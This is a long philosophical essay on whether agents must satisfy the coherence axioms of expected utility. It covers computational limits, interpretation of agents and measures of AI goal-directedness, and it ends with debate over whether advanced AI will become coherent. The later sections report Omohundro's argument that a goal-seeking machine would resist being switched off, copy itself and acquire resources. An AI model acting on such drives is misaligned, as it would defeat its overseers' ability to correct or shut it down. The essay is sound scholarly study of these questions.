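A separate argument for different rules is that coherence takes a lot of work. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Checking every pair of these 3,000 beliefs would take 4,498,500 comparisons, or about 156 eight-hour days at one second each. (They say over six years, which seems to be a mistake.) A computer could check the pairs in moments, but the earlier example of the three voters shows that checking pairs isn't enough, and checking all the beliefs together can be too much work even for a computer.

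In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara found a similar difficulty in making choices. Suppose a shopper picks one ticket at each of two market stalls. Each stall offers a ticket that wins a fruit if a coin lands heads and another that wins a fruit if it lands tails. The same coin toss decides both tickets, and she can eat only one fruit before the other spoils. She is certain to eat if she picks heads at one stall and tails at the other, but eats only half the time if she picks heads at both. Yet the two tickets at each stall look equally good, so someone who decides stall by stall has no reason to pick heads at one and tails at the other.

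She has four combinations to compare with two stalls, and more than a quadrillion with fifty. Camara proved that no efficient procedure finds the best combination in every case, unless P = NP. "Efficient" means the same here as it did for the traders in logical induction. If P = NP, any problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, but 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed that P does not equal NP.

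His proof shows that a perfect shopper could solve a problem known to be hard. Suppose a committee chair has to answer yes or no to fifty questions, and each of 100 members will be content if the chair gives at least one of two particular answers. Nobody knows an efficient method that always satisfies as many members as possible. The shopper's version has fifty stalls, one for each question, with a "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket at each. A hundred-sided die, with one face for each member, replaces the coin. Each ticket wins on the faces of the members whom that answer would satisfy. The shopper eats exactly when the die lands on a member her answers satisfy, so the choices that give her the best chance of eating also satisfy the most members, and the chair could copy them.

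For utility functions that treat all the decisions alike, Camara showed that an agent can efficiently maximise expected utility only if total utility is a sum of separate values, one for each decision. An investor who cares only about her total income would have to be indifferent to risk. (When the function treats decisions differently, an agent can handle some interaction. For example, a buyer can decide separately about sunscreen and a winter coat for each city she might live in, and only then choose the city.)

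The shopper could therefore satisfy the axioms efficiently by maximising a simpler utility function than her own, one that values each stall's fruit separately, but the result can be very bad for her. Suppose there are 98 stalls and a hundred-sided die. Each stall offers a choice between a ticket that wins on the stall's own number and a ticket that wins on 99 or 100. The second ticket is twice as likely to win, so she takes it every time. She then has a 2% chance of winning 98 fruits, of which she can eat only one, and a 98% chance of going hungry.

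She would do better to choose the ticket at each stall that adds the most to those she already holds. At the first stall, she takes the ticket for 99 and 100. A second copy would add nothing, so from then on she takes each stall's own number, and she eats 99% of the time. Camara proved that when extra winnings have diminishing value, this "greedy" procedure always achieves at least half of the best possible expected utility. Assuming a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, he also proved that for many utility functions of this kind, including the square root of total winnings, no efficient procedure that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best result, however small, as the number of decisions grows. The greedy procedure avoids this limit because it breaks the continuity axiom. Its choices match a ranking in which each decision counts infinitely more than the next.

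The theorem is about guarantees that cover every possible set of choices, including very awkward ones, but a shopper with only five stalls can compare all 32 combinations. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara replies that expected utility theory also covers the worst cases, because it requires the best choice every time. A procedure that chooses well 99% of the time and guesses otherwise already violates it. To the objection that people aren't computers, he answers that he only needs to assume they can't efficiently solve problems that no known algorithm solves efficiently. Both replies are good, but they leave open whether a coherent procedure could do well on the choices an agent actually tends to meet. Where it could, the agent would not need to give up the axioms.

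### The best program for the machine

The shopper's greedy choices break the axioms but are recommended because they give her higher expected utility. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), built an ideal of rationality on this kind of judgement. They rejected perfect rationality because choosing takes computation, which takes time. They also thought it wasn't enough for an agent to reach the right answer eventually, since a chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move.

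The statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. But working out how long to think also takes thought, and can be harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian therefore looked for the best program instead of the best action or train of thought. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in its environment.

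One of their illustrations is an automated mail sorter. Suppose a letter arrives every second and goes unsorted if the machine doesn't read it in time. A careful program reads 98% of addresses correctly but needs two seconds for each, so it handles every other letter and sorts 49% of the mail correctly. A hasty program needs only one second per letter and sorts 90% of the mail correctly. The hasty program is better on this machine, but the careful one would be better on a machine twice as fast. Neither program has to calculate expected utility while it runs.

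Psychologists have applied the idea to people. Lieder (2020) defines human rationality as using the cognitive strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources, and Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, develop this into a method for explaining how people think. In simplified form, the best strategy is the one, among those the mind can carry out, that maximises

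expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and computation used.

The flat-hunter illustrates the trade-off if each viewing stands for a step of thought. Suppose each flat is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1,000 to her, and each viewing costs $20. If she takes the first flat worth at least $800, she will view five on average and get one worth $900 on average, which leaves $800 after she pays $100 for viewings. If she views twenty and takes the best, she can expect a flat worth about $952 but will have spent $400, which leaves $552. An aspiration level of $800 gives the best expected result, so satisficing can be the optimal strategy.

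Somebody still has to calculate the $800, and if the flat-hunter does it herself, Good's problem returns. She might instead have a good rule of thumb from evolution or experience, but how closely people fit this picture is an open question. Bossaerts discusses evidence that people facing a hard choice do not seem to decide in advance how much effort to spend on it.

### From the agent to the designer

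Both of these ideals use expected utility to score the agent's program, so the axioms now apply to whoever does the scoring. The mail sorter's designer must decide how bad a misrouted letter is compared with an unsorted one, then average each program's score over the mail she expects. If her preferences among the results were circular, there might be no best program. She doesn't need to check whether the sorter's own choices are coherent.

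The axioms have much less authority on this view. Savage told people to look for conflicts among their choices and remove them. But if someone's habits of thought are already the best her brain can run, removing a conflict could make her worse off, as it would if the shopper gave up her greedy procedure for a coherent one. The force of the exploitation argument depends on the agent's surroundings. A good program will include some defence against cunning traders where they are common, but where they are rare, the defence may do more harm than the occasional loss. The evidence that Arkes and colleagues were looking for would therefore help determine how coherent an agent should be.

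The axioms remain relevant, though, because the designer is better placed to follow them than the program is. She makes one slow decision that governs millions of quick ones, so she has time to reflect on it, as Savage recommended. But she is a limited agent too, and can't compare every possible program. Some critics of building AI around human preferences doubt that people have a suitable ranking of outcomes at all. She also doesn't have to score programs by expected utility. Camara judges a procedure by its worst performance over all sets of choices, as a share of the best possible, and a designer who ranked programs that way would not be maximising an average. The human mind has no designer whose preferences could be coherent, and a psychologist picks the utility function for the model.

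### Reasons to be coherent

The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2005) argues in *Why be rational?* that there are no reasons to comply with the requirements of rationality as such. This doubt is more basic and would apply even to an agent with unlimited time. Daoust (2020) lists intransitive preferences and inconsistent beliefs among the failings that this debate covers.

The person in the earlier example gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, although a good forecast supports 0.8 and 0.2. The forecast gives her a reason to raise the first number and lower the second. Once she has done both, she is coherent, and it is hard to see what further reason she had to become so. When she wonders how likely rain is, she thinks about the forecast and the sky, not about whether her two numbers add up to 1. On Kolodny's account, the pressure she feels to be consistent comes from the reasons she believes she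 has.

Kolodny also thinks that a general reason to be rational would create reasons out of nothing. Suppose a man believes, on poor grounds, that he ought to quit his job. Rationality seems to require him to intend to quit. If there is always a reason to do what rationality requires, his mistake has given him a reason to quit. The philosopher John Broome avoids this by applying the requirement to the combination of belief and intention, so the man can also satisfy it by giving up the belief. Kolodny answers that not every requirement can be satisfied by giving up the belief. Someone who believes that the evidence settles a question should accept the answer, and it would be irrational for her to change her view of the evidence just because she hasn't accepted it.

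Broome's reading fits the coherence axioms, because circular preferences or vulnerability to a Dutch book don't determine which attitude an agent has to change. Kolodny's worry about manufactured reasons is therefore a weak objection to the axioms, but he can still ask why anyone should care about avoiding an incoherent combination of attitudes.

Fogal and Worsnip (2021) reply that coherence belongs to a separate kind of rationality, which cannot be explained as responding to reasons of any sort. If someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, we can tell that something is wrong without checking the weather, though we would have to check it to judge the 0.6 for rain alone. This is a good argument that coherence is a separate standard, but it leaves open why anyone should meet that standard.

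An agent with limited time can use coherence checks to find opinions that need attention. Reviewing the evidence for every opinion takes a long time, but if the agent gives two incompatible claims a probability of 0.6 each, quick addition proves that at least one of the numbers needs attention. The check is less useful when it finds no inconsistency. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, for estimates about prostate cancer screening. They compared how consistent each person's estimates were under Bayes's rule with how close they were to the scientific evidence. The correlation was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

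## Using the axioms to interpret an imperfect agent

Every use of the axioms so far has assumed that the agent's beliefs and preferences are known. Usually an observer has to infer them from the agent's behaviour, and a single act fits many explanations. A man who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may be sure of sunshine and want his neighbours to think him a fool. The first explanation is better because it also explains why he checked the forecast and put on a raincoat. An observer who prefers it assumes that the man's beliefs and desires mostly fit together, and some philosophers think every observer has to assume this. On their view, the coherence axioms are conditions that behaviour must roughly meet before anyone can attribute beliefs and desires to the agent, rather than a description of how people choose or advice on choosing.

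### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

The philosopher Donald Davidson ran experiments on choice at Stanford in the 1950s. In one, which he recounts in *Hempel on Explaining Action*, people faced the same pairs of options in session after session. They didn't realise the pairs were repeated, and they weren't paid until the end. Some of their early choices formed cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, but by the sixth session none did.

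Davidson came to doubt that any experiment could show people's preferences to be thoroughly intransitive. He compared preference with length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third and the third longer than the first, a physicist would suspect the ruler or think that the rods had changed. She would not conclude that length is intransitive, because the numbers on a ruler mean nothing without transitivity. Similarly, Davidson thought that if someone's choices showed no consistency at all, nobody could say what that person's preferences were, so he would not call them irrational.

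David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. He proposed that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that his beliefs should be roughly those that anyone with his evidence would form. The right interpretation is the one that best meets these constraints, even if it doesn't meet them perfectly.

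Daniel Dennett justified the same practice by its results. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its circuits, but she can often predict its next move by asking what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes from Dennett the principle that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) interprets him as denying that there is an observer-independent truth about which systems have goals. Dennett was less sceptical. He thought that only someone who predicts in this way can see the pattern in a system's behaviour, but that whether the predictions succeed is objective.

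### Recognising a mistake

None of the three needs the agent to be perfectly coherent. Suppose a shopper chooses between every possible pair of ten fruits, which makes 45 choices. One ranking fits all but one of them, in which she takes the fruit ranked ninth over the fruit ranked second. No other ranking fits as many of her choices, so an observer can attribute this one to her and treat the exception as a slip or a passing whim. He can identify the exception from her other choices. If he had seen only three choices that formed a circle, he could not have said which of them was the exception.

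If she had tossed a coin for each pair, about 30 of the 120 possible trios of fruit would form a circle. The observer could still look for the ranking that fits her choices best, but it would summarise them badly. He would have little reason to call the choices that don't fit it mistakes, because he can recognise a violation of transitivity only in someone who mostly obeys it.

Allais's experiment also depends on treating the participant as largely rational. Before concluding that she has broken the independence axiom, the experimenter has to assume that she wants more money rather than less, that she understood the percentages and that she took the question seriously. The long record of violations therefore does not refute the interpretive view.

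But the view supports some axioms better than others. An interpreter could use Buchak's theory, which drops independence, to interpret the usual Allais answers and still find someone whose beliefs and desires make sense. Davidson's comparison with length is a good argument for a large degree of transitivity, but it is hard to see how it could establish independence.

### Utility 1 for whatever happened

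An interpreter can also find coherence too easily. The shopper in the money pump started with an apple and a dollar and paid three one-cent fees to get the same apple back. An interpreter could assign a utility of 1 to her exact history of swaps and payments and 0 to every other possible history. At each offer, accepting then leads to 1 and refusing leads to 0, so she maximises expected utility. The trader has not harmed her according to this utility function, since keeping the apple and the dollar would have been worth 0.

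Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) used this trick against an argument about AI. Other researchers had reasoned that a machine much more capable than people would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and that such a machine would be dangerous. Shah accepts that it would look like one, but denies that we can infer anything about its goals from this.

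His version covers any system at all. Let h be everything that has happened up to some moment, and let a be an action. Set U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise. By acting as it does, the system collects 1 at every step, and no other way of acting collects more. (If some other action would keep the system running for longer, U must also be 0 at every step after the first departure, or departing could pay.)

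Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function of this kind, but neither has a goal in the ordinary sense, and it is unclear what exploiting them would mean. To the objection that neither is intelligent, Shah answers that such a system might contain an excellent model of the world and not use it to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build one, but then the reason to expect goals is what people choose to build, not a theorem. He does expect a system that maximises an explicitly stored utility function to have goals, because a function has to be fairly simple to be stored that way.

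In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) reduces the argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. He calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Both points seem right, because the existence of a utility function does not imply a goal, but people who appeal to coherence usually have particular outcomes in mind.

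### Fixing the outcomes in advance

The trick works because it treats whole histories, including the agent's own actions, as outcomes. Transitivity restricts an agent only if the same outcome comes up in more than one of her choices, and a history that records everything she did and everything she turned down never comes up twice.

Suppose the observer instead decides beforehand that an outcome is a fruit together with a sum of money, and that the shopper prefers more money to less. If each swap shows a preference, then

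u(apple, $1.00) < u(quince, $0.99) < u(pear, $0.98) < u(apple, $0.97).

But u(apple, $0.97) < u(apple, $1.00), because more money is better. No function satisfies all four inequalities.

The shopper with ten fruits could answer the 45 questions in 2⁴⁵ ways, about 35 trillion, but only 10! = 3,628,800 of those patterns, or about one in 9.7 million, fit a ranking. If the observer counts "an apple when the alternative was a pear" and "an apple when the alternative was a quince" as different outcomes, all 35 trillion patterns fit a ranking.

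The same holds for much simpler systems. A biologist studying a bacterium that swims in search of food can treat energy as the resource and predict that the bacterium won't use more of it than necessary to reach the food. Her prediction could be wrong, so her claim that the bacterium behaves coherently is testable.

Shah grants that the axioms become more interesting when outcomes are states of the world at a given time. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utilities concern only such snapshots, and he points out that snapshots omit things people care about. (Two worlds could look identical today although somebody broke a promise in one of them.) The reply to him therefore succeeds, but anyone who infers goals from coherence must still explain why the system cares about the outcomes on the list. One possible reason is that developers reward the system for its results, and a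 system that runs in circles gets poor results. This is a claim about training that evidence could count against.

### Broome's reluctant traveller

Choosing the list of outcomes takes judgement, as John Broome shows in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a character called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing.

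Maurice's preferences seem to form a circle, but he can reply that "staying at home" covers two outcomes. Staying at home is pleasant if he has turned down Rome, but cowardly if he has turned down the Alps. His preferences are then not circular, because he ranks the pleasant stay first, then Rome, then the Alps, then the cowardly stay.

If Maurice may always divide an outcome like this, nobody can show that his preferences are intransitive. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is a plausible reason to think worse of an evening at home, but the fact that a quince was also available is a poor reason to think worse of an apple. An interpreter who follows Broome needs a view about what is worth caring about before he can apply transitivity, and the coherence axioms do not provide one. If he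 thinks that reason places no limits on what people may want, he can ask Maurice whether cowardice matters to him, but then he relies on Maurice's word as well as his behaviour.

The finer description also makes completeness harder to check. Completeness now requires Maurice to rank the two ways of staying at home against each other, and no choice could reveal that ranking. If somebody offered him both, he would be turning down another evening at home, not Rome or the Alps.

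An observer can test more directly whether the shopper enjoys trading. If she does, an apple after three swaps could be better for her than one she has held all along, and three cents could be a fair price for the entertainment. The observer can offer to swap her apple for an identical one, for a cent each time. If she refuses, he has some evidence that she was not paying for the fun of trading.

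### Whether the agent has the utilities assigned to it

Even with a sensible list of outcomes, the utility function an observer assigns to an agent may not capture what the agent wants. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that a representation theorem cannot guarantee that it does, because descriptions other than expected utility can fit the same preferences equally well.

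Lyle Zynda had shown how to construct such a description. Say an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. On the usual description, her degrees of belief are 0.6 and 0.4, and she multiplies each by the prize. But one could also say that belief runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain, that her degrees of belief are 6.4 and 4.6, and that she subtracts 1, divides by 9 and then multiplies by the prize. Both descriptions give the same prices. But on the second, her beliefs break the laws of probability, because 6.4 and 4.6 add up to 11, while her degree of belief that it will either rain or not is 10.

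If we define "utility" and "degree of belief" as the numbers in the usual description, coherent agents maximise expected utility by definition, and there is no point in advising them to do it. If the words instead refer to how much someone wants things and how confident she is, the theorem alone does not show that the numbers measure either. The theorem also does not apply to the many people who break the axioms, unless we add some notion of approximate fit.

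This also helps against the history trick. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that an agent's coherence depends on its actual beliefs and preferences, not on whether somebody can rationalise its behaviour. The shopper wants fruit and money, so a utility function on which she cares only about one exact sequence of swaps is false of her, however well it fits her behaviour.

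Lewis thought that having a desire just is a matter of the best overall interpretation, so he needed another way to exclude such functions. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he acknowledged that perverse interpretations can fit behaviour as well as sensible ones, and therefore required interpreters to avoid attributing unreasonable desires, such as a basic desire for a saucer of mud. People can apply this rule to one another because they know roughly what people want. They would be much less certain which desires are unreasonable in a machine.

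### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Dennett's test is whether describing something as having beliefs and desires gives us predictive power we lacked before, so nobody has to decide which desires are reasonable. In *True Believers* he considers a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett rejects it because we could already predict that. Shah's utility function fails for the same reason, since one can write it down only after learning what the system would do in every situation.

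In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the test into a calculation of the probability that a system is an "agent" pursuing a goal rather than a "device". They tried it only in small grid worlds, as Xu and Rivera note.

MacDermott and colleagues measured how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it has a particular goal. In their simplest example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. They begin by describing how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at every level of skill. For each success rate they use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible. They then choose the skill level that best predicts the real mouse, which here is 80%. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a coin toss:

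(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible for one choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. (So reliable an enemy of cheese that it always runs the other way also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its moves just as well.)

The measure avoids the history trick as long as researchers choose outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. A mouse that always runs left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for wanting cheese. If running left counts as an outcome, the same mouse scores the maximum, 0.69, for wanting to run left. Any system that acts without randomness can reach the maximum this way, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model for wanting to produce the text it writes. Researchers therefore have to make Broome's judgement about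 which differences matter when they choose the outcomes.

A utility function that predicts behaviour well may also differ from the one that shaped it. In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a windy grid to reach a goal region, which they widened from one square to four. The score for the real reward fell, because a wider goal is easier to reach by accident. When their program searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

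A high score also doesn't guarantee good predictions in new circumstances. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks lamps will behave identically as long as the cheese is under a lamp, but differently if someone moves the lamp. The score covers only the range of situations in which researchers observed the system, and MacDermott and colleagues left tests that change the situation to future work.

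Xu and Rivera wanted a measure that is easier to compute. Their measure is the probability that pursuing a randomly drawn reward would produce a given pattern of behaviour, divided by the probability that choosing actions at random would produce it. They train a classifier to estimate this ratio. In artificial problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the system stayed in the same state, which it did less when its behaviour was goal-directed.

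Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. One copy got feedback on every token, or fragment of text, and another on a single random token per answer, which they treat as similar to a rare, distant reward. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of training, even in models trained on a different set of problems. They call this evidence preliminary, and the classifier could be detecting a side effect of sparse feedback in models that have no goals.

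In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues gave language models a goal instead of trying to infer one. They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, then measured how fully it used those abilities on a larger task. Most models did not use them fully, and motivational prompts made only a moderate difference. This method distinguishes a lack of effort from a lack of skill, but it cannot reveal a goal that nobody assigned. Researchers looking for such goals have fitted utility functions to models' choices.

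## The prediction that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms

An observer can only interpret behaviour that has already happened. Someone who wants to know what an AI system more capable than any in existence will do has no behaviour to study, and some AI researchers have tried to work it out from the axioms instead. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody can exploit any agent that does not maximise expected utility.
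2. Nobody will be able to exploit a sufficiently advanced AI system.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI system will therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility.

The first premise generalises the money pumps and Dutch books. Philosophers used those to argue about how an agent ought to choose, so a person who ignored them and kept losing money was no evidence against the argument. The second premise is a prediction. It implies that something will remove the faults that cause losses from a capable machine, whether or not anybody persuades the machine that they are faults. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with good decision-making and advanced AI as two subjects that lead people to bring up expected utility.

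The forecast matters because people use it to argue that advanced AI will be dangerous. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists it as one of three reasons to expect superhuman AI to pursue goals. The other two are that people will want goal-directed systems because they are valuable, and that training may produce such systems by accident. Neither depends on the axioms, so the danger could be real even if the forecast is wrong.

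### Omohundro's self-improving machines

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted in 2007 that advanced AI would satisfy the axioms, in a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. Von Neumann and Savage, he noted, had started from axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept, but it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey any particular list of axioms. He thought it was easier to show that breaking them wastes resources, so he restated them as a list of "vulnerabilities", ways for a system to use up space, time, matter or energy without any benefit by its own values. For example, someone with circular preferences among three cities will keep driving from one to the next, wasting time and petrol even if no trader exploits them.

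Omohundro thought the rational agent of economic theory would describe AI much better than it describes people, because he expected a self-improving machine to examine its own design and remove even weaknesses that had never yet harmed it. Evolution, by contrast, removes irrational behaviour only in situations that animals actually meet. Omohundro had once watched a bird attack its own reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, he said, males that ignored them would have left more offspring.

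Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a chess robot that maximises its number of wins will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to copy itself and acquire resources. He calls such tendencies "drives" and says that a sufficiently advanced system will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

*AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes the claim that an AI system of no special design could end up with these drives from the claim that it very likely would. Omohundro gives strong evidence for the first claim by describing a path on which each change makes the machine better at achieving its original goal. Showing that most machines would follow that path requires more. He also added a condition in *AGI-08 Talk* (2008), saying that the machine has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too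 expensive in terms of resources". Much of the later disagreement is about how many resources this would take.

### Yudkowsky's two versions

Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015), a page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He uses "optimisation" to mean anything that makes a system better at its task, including training, programmers' work and the system's own changes to itself. In the strong version of his claim, enough optimisation of a general enough kind removes any behaviour that is plainly worse than an available alternative. If an agent spends $150 on three taxi rides and ends up where it started, the agent or its programmers may notice the waste without having heard of transitivity, or training may reward the agent for staying put.

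Yudkowsky acknowledges that full coherence would take more computation than any real agent has. Suppose someone asks a machine how likely a theorem is to be true, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma suggests a way to prove the theorem, so the machine answers 50%. It has given two claims together a higher probability than it gave one of them alone, although it received no new evidence about the world between the two questions.

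One way to defend the prediction is to assume a weaker standard of rationality that a limited agent can fully meet. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but admits that leaving the standard unspecified is a large gap. (Logical induction, published a year later, is a candidate, but it guarantees very little about any particular day.) He relies instead on the claim that people will not be able to predict any large violation in advance. If a person can work out that the machine will waste money in a certain situation, the machine, being much more capable, can work it out too, and will already have prevented the waste if it is worth preventing.

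A chess beginner is in a similar position with a grandmaster. The grandmaster makes mistakes that a stronger player could point out, but the beginner can't predict them, so she would be foolish to rely on a plan that needs the grandmaster to blunder on move twenty. Likewise, Yudkowsky's weaker version is a good reason not to rely on outwitting a very capable AI system by exploiting a particular inconsistency.

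It is a weaker reason to treat the system as coherent for every purpose. Yudkowsky identifies this step as an assumption, though he knows of no relevant case where it fails. But people can know that faults exist without knowing where they are. Engineers, for example, keep backups because they expect bugs they can't yet locate. Observers might also make up for lower intelligence by running a copy of the system a million times and looking for inconsistencies in its answers, which a beginner can't do with a grandmaster.

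Yudkowsky lists several other ways the forecast could fail. Some violations may do the agent no harm, so it has no reason to spend even a little computing power on removing them. There may be an undiscovered way of making decisions that is better than expected utility. Developers might also make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers while preventing it from improving itself. He concludes that any plan for developing AI safely that depends on the forecast should have a fallback.

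### Four sources of pressure

The second premise requires something to remove the machine's inconsistencies. Self-modification could in principle remove the most inconsistencies, because only a machine that examines itself can fix a fault before it does any harm. But the machine has to find the fault and prefer the repaired version of itself, and checking a large set of opinions for consistency can be too much work even for a computer.

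Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, explains why advanced AI might not satisfy the axioms. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to leave out one of its own. If it builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will sometimes pay to swap C for A. The original machine, which prefers C, will regard each payment as money spent on making things worse. This assumes that the machine cares about what happens and not about which system brings it about. Such a machine would probably still repair an inconsistency that was draining its resources, but it might well keep one that rarely caused losses if it disliked every available repair.

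Training can remove an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers the system's score on the training tasks. Suppose an AI purchasing agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. This circle affects one purchase in 10,000 and wastes $3 each time, an average of 0.03 cents per purchase. The agent also misreads one invoice in a hundred, at a cost of $5 each, or 5 cents per purchase. Fixing the invoice errors is worth more than 160 times as much, so developers with a limited budget will work on those first. Bales makes the same point about opportunity costs in general. Training would also leave inconsistencies that show up only in situations it didn't cover. And if the people who score a model's answers would give Allais's answers themselves, they may reward the model for giving them.

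*Agency and Coherence* describes the pressure from training as weaker than the pressure an agent would face from coherent agents trying to outmanoeuvre it, although even weak pressure adds up if training goes on long enough.

Competition removes an inconsistency when the inconsistency puts a system at a disadvantage to rivals without it. Bales points out that companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote. A board can then have circular preferences among plans even if every director's preferences are transitive, like the shopper who picked whichever fruit won on more counts. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the circles do little harm or because majority voting has other benefits. Many also have rules against reopening a settled question, which would limit the harm from a circle. If AI developers train their systems in similar ways, the systems might all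 have the same inconsistency, and no developer would then lose business to another because of it.

Actual exploiters seem to provide the most direct pressure toward coherence, but they have to know about an inconsistency, want to profit from it, and have the right things to trade. If an AI system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can take advantage. Bales adds that people mostly exploit one another in other ways, such as lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market. A coherent system would still be open to all of these, so a determined exploiter may just switch methods.

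Exploitation could be a greater danger for AI than for people. Bales mentions that an adversary might obtain a system's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation more likely. An exploiter who finds a weakness in one copy of a system can also try to exploit it in every other copy. The owner will want to stop the losses once she notices them, but she could do that with a spending limit or a ban on trading with strangers. Either would protect the system from that exploiter but leave its preferences circular.

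### Bales's verdict

Bales concludes that the argument fails because both premises are false, or at least unsupported. He challenges the first premise with the continuity axiom. An agent that violates this axiom may pay a penny to avoid a risk no matter how small the risk is, which is odd but isn't a guaranteed loss. Elliott Thornley also rejects the first premise, in *There are no coherence theorems*, but because of the completeness axiom. Bales argues against the second premise that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits for an AI system.

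He also doubts that the conclusion would be useful on its own, since any behaviour fits some utility function. To predict anything, a forecaster has to add a claim about the system's goals. Omohundro's prediction that a chess robot would resist being switched off depends on his assumption that it values every game it could ever win. If it cared only about the game in progress, it would have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards.

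In place of the original forecast, Bales suggests that the threat of exploitation will push advanced AI to approximate an agent that nobody can exploit. This pressure will be stronger in situations the system often meets, and strongest where exploitation is a serious risk. He would model advanced AI using expected utility theory alongside game theory and more informal ideas about goals.

Bales is right to reject the second premise, because a single remaining inconsistency that somebody could exploit would make it false. His case against the weaker premise that advanced AI will come very close to full immunity is less secure. He doesn't measure the costs and benefits he compares, and he acknowledges that they are hard to assess. Company boards are also an imperfect comparison, because a board has to combine the preferences of several people, whereas a developer can retrain a single system.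 It is an empirical question how close these pressures would bring a real system to coherence.

### A force without a fixed destination

Grace defends the coherence arguments, but her position is close to Bales's replacement. She thinks incoherence creates a force towards coherence, which can act through the agent, which may want to stop losing things it values, through its makers, or through competition. This gives a reason to expect agents to become more coherent, but doesn't guarantee that they will become fully coherent. She notes that people still give Allais's answers after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that this may be a poor guide to AI, since well-designed computers have quickly matched achievements that took humans that long.

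One of her examples is an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than she had at $5. If the assistant really wants her to have a good membership and keep her money, it has done badly by its own standards and has a reason to change.

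Grace says less about where such changes would lead, because that depends on how a system detects and resolves its conflicts. The shopper in the money pump can remove the cycle in her preferences by reversing any one of the three. Depending on which she reverses, her favourite will be the apple, the pear or the quince. She is coherent in every case, so predicting that she will become coherent is not enough to predict what she will buy.

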